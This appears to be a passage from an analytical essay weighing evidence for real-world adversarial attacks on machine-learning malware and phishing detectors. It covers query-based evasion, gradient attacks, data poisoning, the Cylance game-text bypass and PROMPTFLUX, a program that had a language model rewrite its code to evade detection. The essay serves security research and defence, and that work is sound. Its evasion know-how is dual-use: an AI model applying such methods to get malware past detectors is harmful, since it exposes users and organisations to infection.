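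Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a public contest from 2021, in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach, although a study that ranked attacks by number of queries would place it lower.

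Researchers rarely measure that kind of cost. Among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work involved. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues raise a related concern about studies that test models in isolation.

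This evidence supports the claim that simple methods often work, but none of the three case studies concerns malware. The phishing sample also consists of pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack could make a detector confidently wrong, and the page would then never appear in the sample. Similarly, an incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

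*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, partly because outsiders aren't meant to query them. That argument is weaker for antivirus software, since anyone can install a consumer product and scan files with it, as Rigaki and Garcia did to copy four such products.

### Why researchers still test the worst case

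Nasr and colleagues agree that criminals have rarely used gradients to attack real systems, but a gradient attack can become the easier option. In Gmail's case, changing only a few bytes was enough to mislead the public file-type model, while disguising malware from a specialised scanner usually takes a lot of work.

The full attack on Gmail was less general than the attack on the model alone. Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the test didn't show that the attack could defeat signatures. They also had to remove the file's usual extension, which could prevent some recipients from opening it. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' point that a real attacker has to defeat a whole system.

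Worst-case tests show how much protection remains if a secret leaks or an attacker becomes better informed. They are a poor guide to how much a company should spend on a defence, because that also depends on how common the attack is. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are either too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model or better handled by a measure outside machine learning. They also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

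The results of Lucas and colleagues on adversarial training give an idea of how common an attack has to be. Their model trained on three kinds of attack missed about 8.8% of unaltered malware, compared with 3.9% for the original model. It reduced the success of attacks that move code from 90% to 14%. If q is the share of incoming malware altered in this way, the new model misses less malware overall when

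76q > 4.9(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 6%. For attacks that replace instructions, where success fell only from 26% to 13%, the share would have to be above 27%. The calculation treats every missed file as equally harmful and assumes that the laboratory rates hold in use. A company worried about one expensive targeted attack might accept the loss at a much lower share. Vendors would need field data to estimate q, and a success rate from a laboratory can't replace it.

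### Documented attacks

An earlier version of the paper by Raff and colleagues (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, drawing mainly on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malicious intent, sometimes against production systems. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

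Researchers also produced the best-known bypass of a commercial learned detector. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that adding text from a popular video game to malicious programs made Cylance's antivirus product accept most of them. After analysing the product, the researchers concluded that it was biased in favour of the game. The bypass was a stage 4 attack. Their test didn't show that any criminal had used the method.

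The closest public case to poisoning dates from 2020. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had sent many altered versions of the same file to a shared scanning service. Some of the files couldn't run, but products still assigned them to the family. The submissions and the questionable labels were real, but the intent to corrupt training data is inferred. The case affects stage 1 and differs from the clean-label backdoors described earlier. The public account doesn't measure any damage to a detector.

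In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence team described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted a language model to rewrite its code to avoid detection. Google found the prompts in the program, but judged that it was still in development and saw no evidence that it could compromise a victim's computer. Rewriting code to avoid detection is a form of obfuscation, so the case belongs mainly to stage 2. The finding shows that somebody was trying to automate obfuscation, but not that the rewritten versions could evade learned detectors.

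### Stages without public field evidence

Stage 2 has the best field evidence because obfuscated and packed files contain traces of what their authors did. Researchers can collect these files without a vendor's help, as Mantovani and colleagues did to measure low-entropy packing. But a packed file doesn't show whether its author wanted to evade a learned model, a signature or a human analyst.

The ransomware submissions may be evidence of poisoning at stage 1, but there seems to be no public case of a poisoned file causing a commercial malware detector to fail. There is even less evidence for stage 3, where there seems to be no public case of an attacker tampering with the training of such a detector. Researchers have evaded real products many times at stage 4, but there is no evidence that criminals have used a model's gradients to calculate changes to their malware, or stolen a commercial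 detector's model to prepare an attack.

Vendor secrecy probably explains part of this. Poisoning would leave traces in a company's training data, tampering in its development systems, and repeated queries in its server logs. Outsiders normally see none of these, and a vendor has little reason to publicise a failure. Apruzzese and colleagues could examine the uncertain phishing pages only because a company shared them.

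But vendors may not know about every attack either. A backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests, and a product used offline may not send the vendor any record of an attacker's queries. Some attacks may also be rare because ordinary obfuscation already works well enough for attackers. Public evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies offer rewards for reported weaknesses, publish outlines of their systems and make it easier for researchers to work with them. Vendors could also take a random sample of the malware their products missed and publish what share was packed, what share was altered with benign content and what share was simply new, all without revealing how their products work.
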